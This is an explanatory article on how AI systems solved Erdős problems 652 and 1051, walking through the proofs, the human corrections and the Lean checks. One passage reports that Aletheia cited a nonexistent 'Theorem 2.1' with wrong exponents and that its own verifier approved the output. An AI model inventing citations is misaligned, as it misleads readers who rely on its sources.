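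A third centre is harder to add, because its circles must pass through points where the first two families of circles already cross. Erdős originally conjectured that R(x₃)/√n tends to infinity as n grows. György Elekes disproved this, as Bloom records in the database. For every k, Elekes found sets in which R(xₖ) is at most a constant times √n, where the constant depends on k but not on n.

Mathialagan's *On Bipartite Distinct Distances in the Plane* (2019) gives a simple version of Elekes's construction. The centres are (1, 0), (2, 0), …, (k, 0), and s is a large whole number. The other points have the form (i, √j), where i runs from 1 to s and, for each i, j takes ks consecutive whole values starting at s² + 1 − i². The squared distance from (a, 0) to such a point is (a − i)² + j. The starting value of j cancels the i² in this expression, so the squared distances from any one centre are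 whole numbers in a range of at most 3ks values.

With k = 3 and s = 100, there are 30,000 points besides the centres. Their squared distances from (3, 0) are whole numbers between 9,410 and 10,303, so at most 894 different distances occur. The other two centres have fewer. The bound of 894 is just over five times √n, and this ratio stays about the same as s grows. For general k, the construction shows that αₖ is at most 3√k, and therefore finite. Erdős's remaining question was whether αₖ has to grow with k.

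### Aletheia's proof

Using more than two centres doesn't improve the bound. If we count all the crossings between circles around different centres, the number of pairs of centres appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, so the bound is still 0.71√n for every k. A proof that αₖ grows has to use more about circles in the plane than the fact that two of them meet at most twice.

Aletheia used a theorem that limits the number of incidences, which are pairs of a point and a curve that passes through it. The proof counts the incidences between the points of the set and certain circles, and compares the total with the theorem's limit.

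Around each of x₁, …, xₖ, we draw a circle through each other point of the set. Each of these k centres determines fewer than αₖ√n distances to the other points, so there are fewer than kαₖ√n circles in total. Each of the n − k remaining points lies on one circle around each centre, so there are at least k(n − k) incidences between points and circles.

The upper bound comes from a 1998 theorem of János Pach and Micha Sharir on points and curves. It has two conditions. For some fixed numbers d and s, at most s of the curves may pass through any d given points, and any two curves may meet at most s times. Under these conditions, n points and M curves have at most

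C · (n^(d/(2d−1)) · M^((2d−2)/(2d−1)) + n + M)

incidences, where C depends only on d and s. Three points determine a circle and two circles meet at most twice, so circles satisfy the conditions with d = 3 and s = 2. The exponents are then 3/5 for n and 4/5 for M.

With M = kαₖ√n, the main term is n^(3/5) · n^(2/5) · (kαₖ)^(4/5), which is just n(kαₖ)^(4/5). Comparing the two counts gives

k(n − k) ≤ C · (n(kαₖ)^(4/5) + n + kαₖ√n).

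Dividing by n and letting n tend to infinity with k fixed gives k ≤ C((kαₖ)^(4/5) + 1). When k > 2C, the constant term C on the right is less than k/2, so (kαₖ)^(4/5) is at least k/(2C). Raising both sides to the power 5/4 and dividing by k shows that αₖ is at least a constant times k^(1/4), or αₖ = Ω(k^(1/4)). Therefore αₖ tends to infinity, and the answer to Erdős's question is yes.

### The wrong citation and the wrong exponents

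This is the proof as Feng and colleagues corrected it. Aletheia's output attributed the incidence bound to "Theorem 2.1" of "Pach–Sharir 1992", a result they could not find, and gave the exponents as 2/3 and 2/3 instead of 3/5 and 4/5. They replaced the citation with the 1998 theorem and changed the numbers that followed from it. The Verifier had approved the output with both errors.

With the wrong exponents, the same calculation gives k ≤ C((kαₖ)^(2/3) + 1), so αₖ would be at least a constant times k^(1/2), a stronger result. For k = 10,000, this lower bound is a constant times 100, while the correct exponents give a constant times 10.

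The exponents 2/3 and 2/3 apply when d = 2, meaning that two points determine a curve up to a fixed number of choices. Lines qualify, and so do circles of equal radius, because at most two circles of a given radius pass through two given points. But if the radius can vary, infinitely many circles pass through the same two points, with their centres along the perpendicular bisector. In Elekes's construction, for example, all k centres lie on a line, so any point and its mirror image across that line lie on k common circles.

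One could still apply the theorem with d = 2 by setting s = k, but the constant C would then depend on k, and the theorem doesn't specify how. If C grew quickly enough with k, it would cancel the factor of √k and the proof would fail.

The error did not affect the answer. For any d, the powers of n in the main term combine to give exactly n, and the calculation gives a lower bound proportional to k^(1/(2d−2)), which tends to infinity as k grows. The argument therefore works with any valid exponents of this type, so the repair only required changing the numbers. It is fair to call the original proof incorrect as written, because its main step relied on a bound that its source doesn't supply, but the plan of the proof was sound.

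The exponents are also less wrong than they look. Aronov and Sharir (2002), in *Cutting Circles into Pseudo-Segments and Improved Bounds for Incidences*, showed that one can cut M arbitrary circles into slightly more than M^(3/2) arcs so that any two arcs meet at most once. Arcs of this kind behave much like pieces of straight lines, which leads to better bounds for circles. The best planar bound that Sharir, Sheffer and Zahl (2012) cite in *Improved bounds for incidences between points and circles* is, apart from logarithmic factors,

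n^(2/3) · M^(2/3) + n^(6/11) · M^(9/11) + n + M.

The first term has the same exponents as Aletheia's bound, and it is larger than the second as long as there are fewer than about n^(4/5) circles. Aletheia's proof has only about √n. The logarithmic factors matter, because a factor of log n in the first term would eventually exceed any fixed k and break the proof. Still, a specialist could have justified a bound close to Aletheia's by citing a different result.

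Feng and colleagues also changed a detail that doesn't affect the result, and their version is arguably worse than Aletheia's. Aletheia had bounded R(xₖ) by (αₖ + ε)√n for an arbitrary ε > 0 and then let ε shrink to zero. Feng and colleagues objected that n depends on ε, and used αₖ without the ε. But there may be no smallest number that satisfies the definition of αₖ. When k = 1, for example, every positive number satisfies it and zero does not. So αₖ has to be a greatest lower bound, which makes the ε necessary. The dependence on ε causes no trouble if n tends to infinity first, while ε stays fixed.

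### GPT-5.2 Pro's solution

While Feng and colleagues were writing their paper, Mehmet Mars Seven posted a solution to the same problem by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website that collects language models' attempts at open problems. The site marks a problem as "solved" when a model produces a claimed solution, even if no one has checked it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that only one or two percent of the attempts succeed. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to this problem is easy to check because it relies on a theorem that gives the answer almost immediately.

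Mathialagan's theorem concerns a set of k points and a set of n points, where k is between 2 and n^(1/3). Some point in the smaller set has at least a constant times √(kn) distinct distances to the larger set. To answer Erdős's question, let the smaller set be x₁, …, xₖ and the larger set be all the other points. Then one of R(x₁), …, R(xₖ) is at least a constant times √(kn). R(xₖ) is the largest of these values, so it satisfies the same bound. Since k is fixed, k ≤ n^(1/3) once n is large enough.

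This gives αₖ = Ω(√k), the growth rate that Aletheia's mistaken exponents would have produced. Elekes's construction shows that αₖ is at most 3√k, so GPT-5.2 Pro's solution determines the growth rate up to a constant factor, while Aletheia's corrected proof shows only that αₖ grows.

Mathialagan's proof adapts a method that László Székely used for distinct distances in 1997. It uses the same circles and treats each arc between neighbouring points on a circle as an edge joining those points. Every point lies on k circles, so this network has about kn edges. Circles with only one or two points are left out, but there are too few of them to matter. By the crossing lemma, a network in the plane with n points and e edges has at least a constant times e³/n² crossings, provided that e is at least 4n and no two points are joined more than once. With e ≈ kn, that is a constant times k³n crossings.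 But there are fewer than kαₖ√n circles and any two cross at most twice, so there are at most k²αₖ²n crossings. Therefore αₖ² is at least a constant times k.

The difficulty is again that circles of different radii can share two points, so several edges may join the same pair. When this happens, the centres of those circles lie on the perpendicular bisector of the pair. Mathialagan uses a bound on the number of lines that contain many of the centres to show that deleting the excess edges removes at most half of the network.

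For Erdős's question, where k stays fixed, a much cruder count is enough. A line through the centre of a circle bisects at most two of its arcs, and at most k − 1 lines join that centre to the others. Deleting every troublesome arc therefore removes at most 2(k − 1) arcs from each circle and fewer than 2k²αₖ√n in total, which is negligible compared with kn when n is large. The crossing lemma then gives the correct growth rate with only a short extra argument and no incidence theorem for circles.

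### An "immediate reduction"

Feng and colleagues describe Erdős-652 as solved by "immediate reduction" to existing results. The phrase fits GPT-5.2 Pro's solution exactly, since it only applies Mathialagan's theorem to the first k points. Aletheia had to do somewhat more, choosing the circles, counting the incidences and taking the limit in the right order, but these steps are routine for a specialist. Székely's 1997 proof already drew circles around points to count distances, and an incidence bound is the natural next thing to try.

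The new part of the solution was the link between Erdős's question and an existing theorem. The question appears in a 1997 paper, and the theorem of Pach and Sharir that answers it came out a year later, but as far as anyone has found, nobody connected the two for 27 years. The delay probably reflects how few people had considered the question more than its difficulty. A second model made a similar connection within weeks, using a different theorem.

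Mathialagan's result was also easy to miss. It came out of a 2019 summer research programme for undergraduates and appeared in a journal in 2021. It concerns distances between two separate sets, a problem that Mathialagan credits to Elekes, not to Erdős. Aletheia could browse the web but still based its proof on an older, weaker tool.

Whether Aletheia's solution was the first depends on how explicitly a published theorem must state an answer to count as a solution. Bloom's entry credits only Mathialagan and mentions neither AI system. On that view, both systems merely identified an existing answer. Feng and colleagues count the result as an autonomous resolution, although they find it plausible that people had already discovered such solutions implicitly, as special cases of more general theorems. This clearly happened with Erdős-652, since Mathialagan's theorem contains a stronger answer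 than Aletheia's. The proof is Aletheia's own as far as anyone can tell, but calling it the "first correct solution" is generous.

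## Erdős-1051: when a fast-converging series is irrational

Erdős-1051 concerns sums of the form 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …, where a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … are positive whole numbers. Such a sum is always finite, and the question is how fast the numbers must grow to guarantee that it is irrational. Feng and colleagues found papers on closely related questions but none that fully answers this one, whereas Erdős-652 turned out to follow from a published theorem.

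The sum can be rational if aₙ grows slowly. For example, if aₙ = n, each term 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so almost everything cancels and the sum is 1. Exponential growth doesn't rule out a rational sum either, since aₙ = 2ⁿ gives 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6. Erdős and the American mathematician Ronald Graham asked in their 1980 problem book whether doubly exponential growth guarantees an irrational sum.

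### The growth condition

A sequence grows doubly exponentially if its exponent grows exponentially, as in 2^(2ⁿ), which begins 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Each term is the square of the one before, so the number of digits roughly doubles at every step.

To compare other sequences with this one, let xₙ be the 2ⁿ-th root of aₙ, so that aₙ = xₙ^(2ⁿ). For 2^(2ⁿ), every xₙ is 2. Erdős and Graham's condition is that lim inf xₙ > 1. The limit inferior (lim inf) is the lowest value that a sequence keeps returning to or coming close to, however far along one looks. If the xₙ cycled through 256, 16, 4, 2 forever, the lim inf would be 2.

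The condition therefore means that, for some fixed number c > 1, aₙ is at least c^(2ⁿ) from some point on. This c may be only slightly above 1. With c = 1.01, the lower bound is still below 4 when n = 7, but above 26,000 when n = 10 and above 700 million when n = 11. The sequence 2ⁿ does not satisfy the condition, because its 2ⁿ-th root tends to 1.

Erdős and Graham wrote that the condition "should be enough", and that irrationality is "not too hard" to show if aₙ grows rapidly enough. Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote both remarks in *Irrationality of rapidly converging series*, the follow-up paper to Aletheia's solution. Erdős repeated the question in 1988 in *On the Irrationality of Certain Series*, where it takes up two sentences in a long list of other problems.

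### A test for irrationality

The usual way to prove that a sum like this is irrational dates back at least to Joseph Fourier's proof for the number e, although many mathematicians attribute it to Kurt Mahler. Take a series of positive fractions. Let S be the sum of the first few, D a common denominator of those few, and r the sum of the rest. If the whole series adds up to p/q, then qDr equals Dp − qDS, which is a whole number. It is also positive, so it is at least 1, and Dr is at least 1/q.

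If the sum is rational, the scaled remainder Dr therefore stays away from zero. The sum must be irrational if Dr gets arbitrarily close to zero as more terms are added. For e = 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + …, the terms up to 1/N! have the common denominator N!. The scaled remainder is 1/(N + 1) + 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)) + …, which is less than 1/N, so e is irrational.

The test also works for aₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), where the series begins 1/64 + 1/4,096 + 1/16,777,216. Each denominator in the first n − 1 terms is the product of two different numbers from a₁, …, aₙ, so Pₙ = a₁a₂⋯aₙ is a common denominator. This product equals 2^(2·2ⁿ − 2), and the remainder is slightly more than its first term, 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) = 2^(−3·2ⁿ). The scaled remainder is thus about 2^(−2ⁿ − 2). For n = 2, 3 and 4, this is 1/64, 1/1,024 and 1/262,144. The scaled remainder tends to zero, so the sum is irrational.

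The test works in this example because the remainder shrinks like 2^(−3·2ⁿ), while the common denominator grows only like 2^(2·2ⁿ). In the simpler series 1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + …, the 3 becomes a 2, and the test can fail. Erdős and Straus, in *On the Irrationality of Certain Ahmes Series* (1964), start from the example 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/43 + … = 1. Each denominator is one more than the product of all the earlier ones, so the denominators grow doubly exponentially, with xₙ approaching about 1.26. The first two terms have the common denominator 6 and leave a remainder of 1/6. The first three have the common denominator 42 and leave 1/42, and the pattern continues, so the scaled remainder is exactly 1 at every stage.

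Doubly exponential growth is therefore not enough for sums of 1/aₙ. In Erdős-1051, each number appears in two neighbouring terms. This makes the terms much smaller without requiring a larger common denominator.

### Earlier results

Erdős published a theorem in 1975 that covers very fast growth. It proves that the sum of 1/nₖ is irrational if the 2ᵏ-th root of nₖ is unbounded and nₖ is greater than k^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0. In Erdős-1051, nₖ is aₖaₖ₊₁, so the second condition holds automatically and the 2ᵏ-th root of nₖ is xₖ times the square of xₖ₊₁. The theorem therefore proves irrationality if the xₖ tend to infinity, which is how Barreto and colleagues interpret "rapidly enough". It does not apply if the xₖ are bounded, as they are for 2^(2ⁿ).

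Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051*, a page with a Lean version of the problem, interprets Erdős's remark differently, as the condition that aₙ₊₁ ≥ C·aₙ² for some constant C > 0. Erdős's 1988 paper says only "rapidly". This condition does include 2^(2ⁿ), and the regular growth makes the irrationality test easy to apply. Up to constant factors, aₙ₋₁ is at most the square root of aₙ, aₙ₋₂ is at most the fourth root, and so on. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + … sums to 1, the product a₁⋯aₙ₋₁ is at most aₙ times a factor that grows no faster than exponentially. The scaled remainder is about this product divided by aₙ₊₁, which is at least C·aₙ², so the remainder tends to zero.

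Some sequences were easier still. For example, if aₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), then aₙaₙ₊₁ = 8^(2ⁿ), and Erdős and Straus had already proved in 1964 that sums with denominators of this form are irrational.

More recently, Jaroslav Hančl and Robert Tijdeman studied Cantor series, whose terms have the form cₙ/(a₁a₂⋯aₙ). The terms in Erdős-1051 have this form too if cₙ is the product a₁⋯aₙ₋₂, because everything except 1/(aₙ₋₁aₙ) cancels. According to Barreto and colleagues, Hančl and Tijdeman's theorem then proves irrationality under three extra conditions:

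- aₙ never divides a₁⋯aₙ₋₂.
- The ratio of a₁⋯aₙ₋₂ to aₙ comes arbitrarily close to zero.
- The ratio of a₁⋯aₙ₋₂ to aₙ₋₁aₙ tends to zero.

The third condition excludes sequences that repeatedly make a large jump and then grow slowly for several terms. Erdős and Graham's condition allows them.

### Why irregular growth is harder

A sequence can be built from blocks of four consecutive numbers, with each block starting at the 16th power of the previous block's first number. The first block is 65,536, 65,537, 65,538 and 65,539, the second starts at 2^256, and the third starts at 2^4096. Since 65,536 is 2^16, the xₙ in the first block are about 256, 16, 4 and 2, and this pattern repeats in every block. The lim inf is therefore 2, so the sequence satisfies Erdős and Graham's condition.

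But the scaled remainder does not tend to zero. After the first two terms, it is about a₁a₂/a₄, or 65,534. After the third, it is about a₁a₂a₃/a₅, or roughly 2^−208, because a₅ starts the second block. It then rises to about 2^320 within the second block and becomes tiny again at the jump to the third.

None of the results above covers this sequence. The xₙ are bounded, so Erdős's 1975 theorem doesn't apply. The aₙ barely grow within a block, so aₙ₊₁ is often far smaller than any fixed multiple of aₙ². Hančl and Tijdeman's third ratio is about 2^64 at n = 8 and larger at the end of the next block.

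The sum is still irrational, because the test only requires the scaled remainder to be close to zero infinitely often, and that happens at the end of every block. Such places are easy to see in this example, but a general proof has to show that they exist in every sequence that satisfies the condition, including those with no pattern. Aletheia's proof does this indirectly, by showing that a rational sum would force the sequence to grow regularly.

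### The proof

Only a₁ can equal 1, so dropping the first term of the series leaves numbers that are all at least 2. The published proof drops a longer initial stretch, but one term is enough. Let b₁ = a₂, b₂ = a₃ and so on. The dropped term is a fraction, so removing it doesn't affect whether the sum is rational. The growth condition still holds because the 2ⁿ-th root of bₙ is xₙ₊₁², whose lim inf is also above 1.

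Now suppose that the remaining series adds up to a fraction p/q. Let Pₙ = b₁b₂⋯bₙ, with P₀ = 1, and let Rₙ be the remainder that starts with the term 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁). Define

Kₙ = qPₙRₙ.

Pₙ is a common denominator of all the terms before Rₙ. As in the irrationality test, it follows that Kₙ is a positive whole number, so Kₙ ≥ 1.

Kₙ₊₁ also has an upper bound. Since bₖ₊₁ − bₖ is at least 1, the term 1/(bₖbₖ₊₁) is at most 1/bₖ − 1/bₖ₊₁. Summing these differences from k = n + 1 onward leaves only 1/bₙ₊₁, so Rₙ₊₁ ≤ 1/bₙ₊₁. Multiplying by qPₙ₊₁ gives Kₙ₊₁ ≤ qPₙ.

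The next step relates Kₙ to Kₙ₊₁. By definition, Rₙ = 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁) + Rₙ₊₁. If we multiply this by qPₙ₊₁, the left side becomes bₙ₊₁Kₙ, the first term on the right becomes qPₙ₋₁ and the second becomes Kₙ₊₁. Therefore

bₙ₊₁Kₙ = qPₙ₋₁ + Kₙ₊₁.

Since Kₙ is at least 1 and Kₙ₊₁ is at most qPₙ, this gives bₙ₊₁ ≤ q(Pₙ₋₁ + Pₙ). Each bₙ is at least 2, so Pₙ₋₁ is at most half of Pₙ. Hence bₙ₊₁ ≤ CPₙ, where C = 3q/2.

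This inequality means that if the sum is rational, no number in the sequence can be more than C times the product of all the earlier ones. The sequence of blocks violates this for every C, since each new block starts at a number far larger than the product of all the numbers before it.

Multiplying the inequality by Pₙ gives Pₙ₊₁ ≤ CPₙ², which is equivalent to CPₙ₊₁ ≤ (CPₙ)². The 2ⁿ-th root of CPₙ therefore never increases with n, and it is always at least 1, so it converges. Since the 2ⁿ-th root of C tends to 1, the 2ⁿ-th root of Pₙ converges to the same limit. The published proof makes the same argument with logarithms.

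Let L² be this limit, with L positive. Since bₙ = Pₙ/Pₙ₋₁, the 2ⁿ-th root of bₙ is the 2ⁿ-th root of Pₙ divided by the 2ⁿ-th root of Pₙ₋₁. The first tends to L². The second is the square root of the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th root of Pₙ₋₁, so it tends to L. Their quotient therefore tends to L:

bₙ^(1/2ⁿ) → L.

A rational sum thus forces these roots to settle down to a single value. By the growth condition, L is greater than 1.

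With growth this regular, we can estimate the remainder as in the example 2^(2ⁿ). For any fixed D between 1 and L, bₖ is at least D^(2ᵏ) when k is large, so bₖbₖ₊₁ is at least D^(3·2ᵏ). The terms of Rₙ are then at most D^(−3·2ⁿ), D^(−3·2ⁿ⁺¹) and so on. Each of these bounds is the square of the one before, so for large n their sum is at most twice the first, which gives Rₙ ≤ 2D^(−3·2ⁿ).

On the other hand, Kₙ ≥ 1 means that Rₙ ≥ 1/(qPₙ). Combining the two bounds gives

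Pₙ ≥ D^(3·2ⁿ)/(2q).

Taking 2ⁿ-th roots and letting n tend to infinity, we get L² ≥ D³. Since D can be arbitrarily close to L, it follows that L² ≥ L³, so L is at most 1. This contradicts L > 1, so the sum must be irrational.

The proof uses the growth condition only to show that L is greater than 1. For aₙ = 2ⁿ, whose sum is 1/6, L is 1 and the proof reaches no contradiction. For the simpler series 1/b₁ + 1/b₂ + …, the last step would give only L² ≥ L², which is always true. In Erdős-1051, the gap between the exponents 2 and 3 leaves slack in the argument, and Barreto and colleagues later proved a sharper theorem with the golden ratio, about 1.618, in place of the base 2.

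Feng and colleagues report one small mistake in the model's version of this proof, which used strict inequalities in the upper bound for Rₙ₊₁. The two sides are equal when bₖ and bₖ₊₁ are consecutive integers, as in 1/(2·3) = 1/2 − 1/3. Replacing "less than" with "at most" fixes the mistake without changing the rest of the proof.

### The grading dispute

This proof differs from the one Aletheia produced in its December 2025 run. Five mathematicians graded that earlier output. Four considered it correct apart from small inaccuracies of the kind the team also corrected in other solutions, and the fifth marked it incorrect.

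The five graders disagreed about a deduction that the model justified with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". A linear recurrence computes each term of a sequence as a fixed linear combination of earlier terms. Four graders thought the deduction was standard enough to accept without more detail, while the fifth thought it was not rigorous enough. An internal debate did not settle the disagreement, so for this problem only, Feng and colleagues published the solution from another run and included both outputs in their public log.

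The disputed deduction probably corresponds to the step showing that the 2ⁿ-th root of Pₙ converges. Taking logarithms of Pₙ₊₁ ≤ CPₙ² gives log Pₙ₊₁ ≤ 2 log Pₙ + log C, a linear recurrence with ≤ in place of =. If so, a complete argument takes only a few lines, and the four graders were right that nothing serious was missing.

The fifth grader's caution was reasonable, though. Readers can't check an appeal to unnamed theorems, and Aletheia's solution to Erdős-652 gave the wrong exponents for a theorem it did name. So counting Erdős-1051 as a success of the December run depends partly on the majority's judgement about how much detail a proof needs.

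It is also unclear which system wrote the published proof. Feng and colleagues say the later run was for "ablation purposes", meaning it tested how well the problems can be solved with part of the system removed, but they don't name the system in their account of the dispute. In the companion paper about Aletheia, they describe an ablation in which they gave the 13 solved problems to Gemini Deep Think, without Aletheia's separate cycle of generating, verifying and revising. Deep Think used the same underlying model as Aletheia and about twice as much computation per problem on average. It solved eight of the 13, including Erdős-1051.

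If the published proof comes from that test, Deep Think wrote it, not Aletheia. This would barely weaken the claim that an AI system solved the problem without human help, since both systems found a solution. But the published proof would not be evidence that Aletheia's verification procedure is useful.

### The check in Lean

Kevin Barreto, who co-wrote both the Aletheia paper and the follow-up, formalized the solution in Lean. Asher (2026), in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, pointed other Lean users to this formalization on 31 January, just after the follow-up paper came out. Of the four problems, Feng and colleagues report a Lean formalization only for Erdős-1051.

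The formalization removes any reasonable doubt that the published solution is correct, but it can't resolve the dispute over the December output. The graders disagreed about whether a step needed to be spelled out, and the formalization can't settle that because Lean required Barreto to spell out every step.

A Lean proof also depends on how the problem is stated in Lean. Google DeepMind's version starts the sequence at a₀ instead of a₁, which squares the lim inf but can't change whether it is greater than 1. Lean's treatment of the limit superior can matter more. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe a system of AI agents that translates whole research papers into Lean. While formalizing a different Erdős problem, they found that the limit superior of an unbounded sequence of real numbers is 0 in Lean, though mathematicians would call it infinite. They had to rewrite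 their statement as a result.

The same convention applies to the lim inf. If the xₙ tend to infinity, their real-valued lim inf is 0 in Lean, so the requirement that it be greater than 1 fails. Google DeepMind's growth condition appears to use ordinary real numbers, in which case it leaves out the fastest-growing sequences. The mathematical result is unaffected, because Erdős's 1975 theorem and the proof above both cover those sequences.

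Zhang and colleagues also used their system on the follow-up paper. It produced complete Lean proofs of four theorems, with 111 lemmas and theorems in 8,513 lines of code, and the computation cost about $257. The sharper theorem in that paper implies the answer to Erdős-1051 and has a different proof, so Erdős-1051 now has a second computer-checked proof. Zhang and colleagues stress that Erdős-1051 is "the easy part" of the paper.

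### How significant the result is

Feng and colleagues "tentatively believe" that Aletheia's solution is an early example of an AI system autonomously solving a "slightly non-trivial" open Erdős problem of "somewhat broader (mild) mathematical interest". They write that the right expert could easily have answered any of the open questions that Aletheia solved, "perhaps with the exception of Erdős-1051".

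The claim of novelty has decent support. Barreto and colleagues found many variants and generalizations of Erdős's 1975 theorem, but none for series whose terms contain products of neighbouring numbers. One of these colleagues, Vjekoslav Kovač, was not an author of the Aletheia paper. Feng and colleagues write that no earlier human argument seems to have directly inspired the solution, although they recognize in it the classical idea of applying Mahler's test to the remainder of a series.

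The 1964 paper by Erdős and Straus contains another precedent for the general strategy. They assume that a sum of 1/nₖ is rational, use this to construct a sequence of positive integers, and show that the sequence is eventually constant. This forces the denominators to follow the rule nₖ₊₁ = nₖ² − nₖ + 1, as in the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/43 + …. Aletheia's argument for Erdős-1051 also derives regular growth from rationality, but it needs only rationality, whereas Erdős and Straus have to assume at the start that the growth is fairly regular.

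The amount of computation suggests the problem was not especially hard for Aletheia. In February 2026, Google DeepMind ran newer versions of Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Every candidate solution it returned there took more computation than its solution to Erdős-1051. The underlying models were different, so this is only a rough comparison. Deep Think's results don't match the experts' ranking of the four problems either. It solved Erdős-1051 but failed on Erdős-1040, which the experts rated less significant.

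## How people and AI extended the result on Erdős-1051

When Erdős and Graham posed the problem, they also asked what "the strongest theorem of this type" would be. Kevin Barreto, Jiwon Kang, Sang-hyun Kim, Vjekoslav Kovač and Shengtong Zhang gave an answer at the end of January 2026, less than two months after Aletheia's run. Kovač had written a 2025 paper with Terence Tao on the irrationality of similar series.

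Barreto and colleagues replace the base 2 in the growth condition with the golden ratio φ = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, which is the positive solution of φ² = φ + 1. For sums of the form 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + …, their main theorem has two parts:

- If the φⁿ-th root of aₙ tends to infinity, the sum is irrational.
- For every number C > 1, there is a strictly increasing sequence of positive whole numbers whose φⁿ-th roots tend to C and whose sum is rational.

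The first part answers Erdős-1051 again, because 2ⁿ grows faster than φⁿ. It also covers sequences that grow roughly like 2^(1.7ⁿ), which Erdős and Graham's condition excludes. When n = 20, 2^(1.7ⁿ) has about 12,000 digits, while 2^(2ⁿ) has more than 300,000.

### Where the golden ratio comes from

The golden ratio comes from applying the irrationality test to regular growth. After the term 1/(aₙ₋₁aₙ), the common denominator is a₁a₂⋯aₙ and the remainder is roughly its own first term, 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁). The scaled remainder is therefore about

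a₁a₂⋯aₙ₋₁ / aₙ₊₁.

Suppose that aₙ = exp(cⁿ) for some c > 1, ignoring that aₙ should be a whole number. The exponents in the numerator add up to c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹, or about cⁿ/(c − 1), and the exponent in the denominator is cⁿ⁺¹. The quotient tends to zero if cⁿ⁺¹ is larger than cⁿ/(c − 1), that is, if c(c − 1) > 1, or c² > c + 1. This is true exactly when c is greater than φ.

For c = 1.7, the exponents are about 1.43 × 1.7ⁿ in the numerator and 1.7 × 1.7ⁿ in the denominator, so the test works. For c = 1.5, they are about 2 × 1.5ⁿ and 1.5 × 1.5ⁿ, and the scaled remainder grows without limit. At the threshold, with aₙ = C^(φⁿ), the quotient equals C^(−φ²) for every n, so the test is inconclusive.

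### Rational sums at the threshold

The second part of the theorem needs its own proof, because a sum can be irrational even when the test is inconclusive. For each n, Barreto and colleagues allow aₙ to be any whole number in a certain range, and show that the possible sums fill whole intervals of the number line. Every interval contains a rational number, so at least one of the allowed sequences has a rational sum, although the proof doesn't construct it.

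The sums leave no gaps if adjusting each number can make up for the jump caused by changing the number before it. Raising aₙ by 1 lowers the term 1/(aₙ₋₁aₙ) by about 1/(aₙ₋₁aₙ²). If m is the smallest allowed value of aₙ₊₁, moving aₙ₊₁ from the top of its range down to m raises the term 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) by nearly 1/(aₙm). This is enough to make up for the drop if m is well below aₙ₋₁aₙ.

Each number must therefore be smaller than the product of the two before it, so its logarithm must be smaller than the sum of their logarithms. Logarithms proportional to φⁿ give exact equality, because φⁿ⁺¹ = φⁿ + φⁿ⁻¹. Barreto and colleagues get strict inequality by using numbers of size roughly C^(φⁿ + n²), since (n − 1)² + n² is eventually much larger than (n + 1)². The φⁿ-th roots still tend to C because n² is negligible compared with φⁿ.

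### Sequences that grow irregularly

The calculation with exp(cⁿ) also assumes regular growth, but the first part of the theorem has to cover irregular sequences. That part requires μₙ = (log aₙ)/φⁿ to tend to infinity. For strictly increasing sequences, Barreto and colleagues eventually proved that μₙ only needs to be unbounded. Such a sequence can increase by 1 at nearly every step, as long as it makes large enough jumps infinitely often.

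Their proof adapts Erdős's 1975 paper *Some Problems and Results on the Irrationality of the Sum of Infinite Series*. It uses indices N for which the value of μₙ at N + 1 exceeds every earlier value by a factor of more than 1 + 1/N². There must be infinitely many such N. Otherwise, from some point on, the highest value so far could grow by at most a factor of 1 + 1/N² at each step. The product of all these factors is only about 3.7, so μₙ would be bounded, but μₙ is unbounded. Erdős attributed this trick to the French mathematician Émile Borel.

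Let M be the largest value of μₙ before a peak. Each earlier number aₖ is then at most exp(Mφᵏ). Since φ + φ² + … + φᴺ⁻¹ is less than φᴺ⁺¹, the numerator of the scaled remainder is at most exp(Mφᴺ⁺¹). The denominator is larger than exp((1 + 1/N²)Mφᴺ⁺¹), so the quotient is at most aₙ^(−1/(N² + 1)), where n = N + 1. Along the peaks, log aₙ grows at least exponentially, so it still tends to infinity when divided by N² + 1, and the quotient tends to zero.

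This estimate covers only the first term of the remainder. The rest is easy to control if aₙ is always at least eⁿ, but a sequence that sometimes falls below eⁿ needs a longer argument with a more careful choice of peaks.

This proof has little in common with the published solution to Erdős-1051 apart from the irrationality test. The base 2 in that solution comes from the inequality Pₙ₊₁ ≤ CPₙ². For a sequence like 2^(1.7ⁿ), the 2ⁿ-th roots tend to 1, so the argument gives no contradiction. Sharper estimates alone would not have lowered the base to φ.

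### Longer products and Sylvester's sequence

The theorem also covers series whose terms are 1 divided by the product of d consecutive numbers. The scaled remainder is then about a₁⋯aₙ₋₁ divided by the number d − 1 places after aₙ. Comparing exponents as before gives a threshold ψ satisfying ψᵈ = ψᵈ⁻¹ + 1. ψ is 2 for d = 1, φ for d = 2, about 1.466 for d = 3 and about 1.197 for d = 10. Both parts of the theorem hold with ψ in place of φ, so the sequence can grow more slowly when the products are longer.

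For d = 1, the series is 1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + …, and neither part is new. The first follows from Erdős's 1975 theorem. A well-known example of the second is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/43 + … = 1, whose denominators form Sylvester's sequence.

Rational sums at this threshold are exceptional if the growth is very regular. Koizumi (2026) proved in *Irrationality of the Reciprocal Sum of Doubly Exponential Sequences* that, for almost every real number α > 1, every sequence of positive integers aₙ whose ratio to α^(2ⁿ) tends to 1 has an irrational reciprocal sum. Barreto and colleagues require only that the 2ⁿ-th roots converge, which allows aₙ to differ from α^(2ⁿ) by a factor as large as α^(n²), so the two results are compatible.

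### The weighted version

A more general theorem allows each number in the product to have its own exponent, or weight, as in the sum of 1/(aₙ²aₙ₊₁). It also allows numerators other than 1 if they grow slowly enough. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the threshold is again the best possible. With larger weights, there is a gap between the growth that guarantees an irrational sum and the growth at which Barreto and colleagues found rational ones. For the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₂²aₙ₊₃), the base is about 1.914 for the guarantee and about 1.345 for the rational sums.

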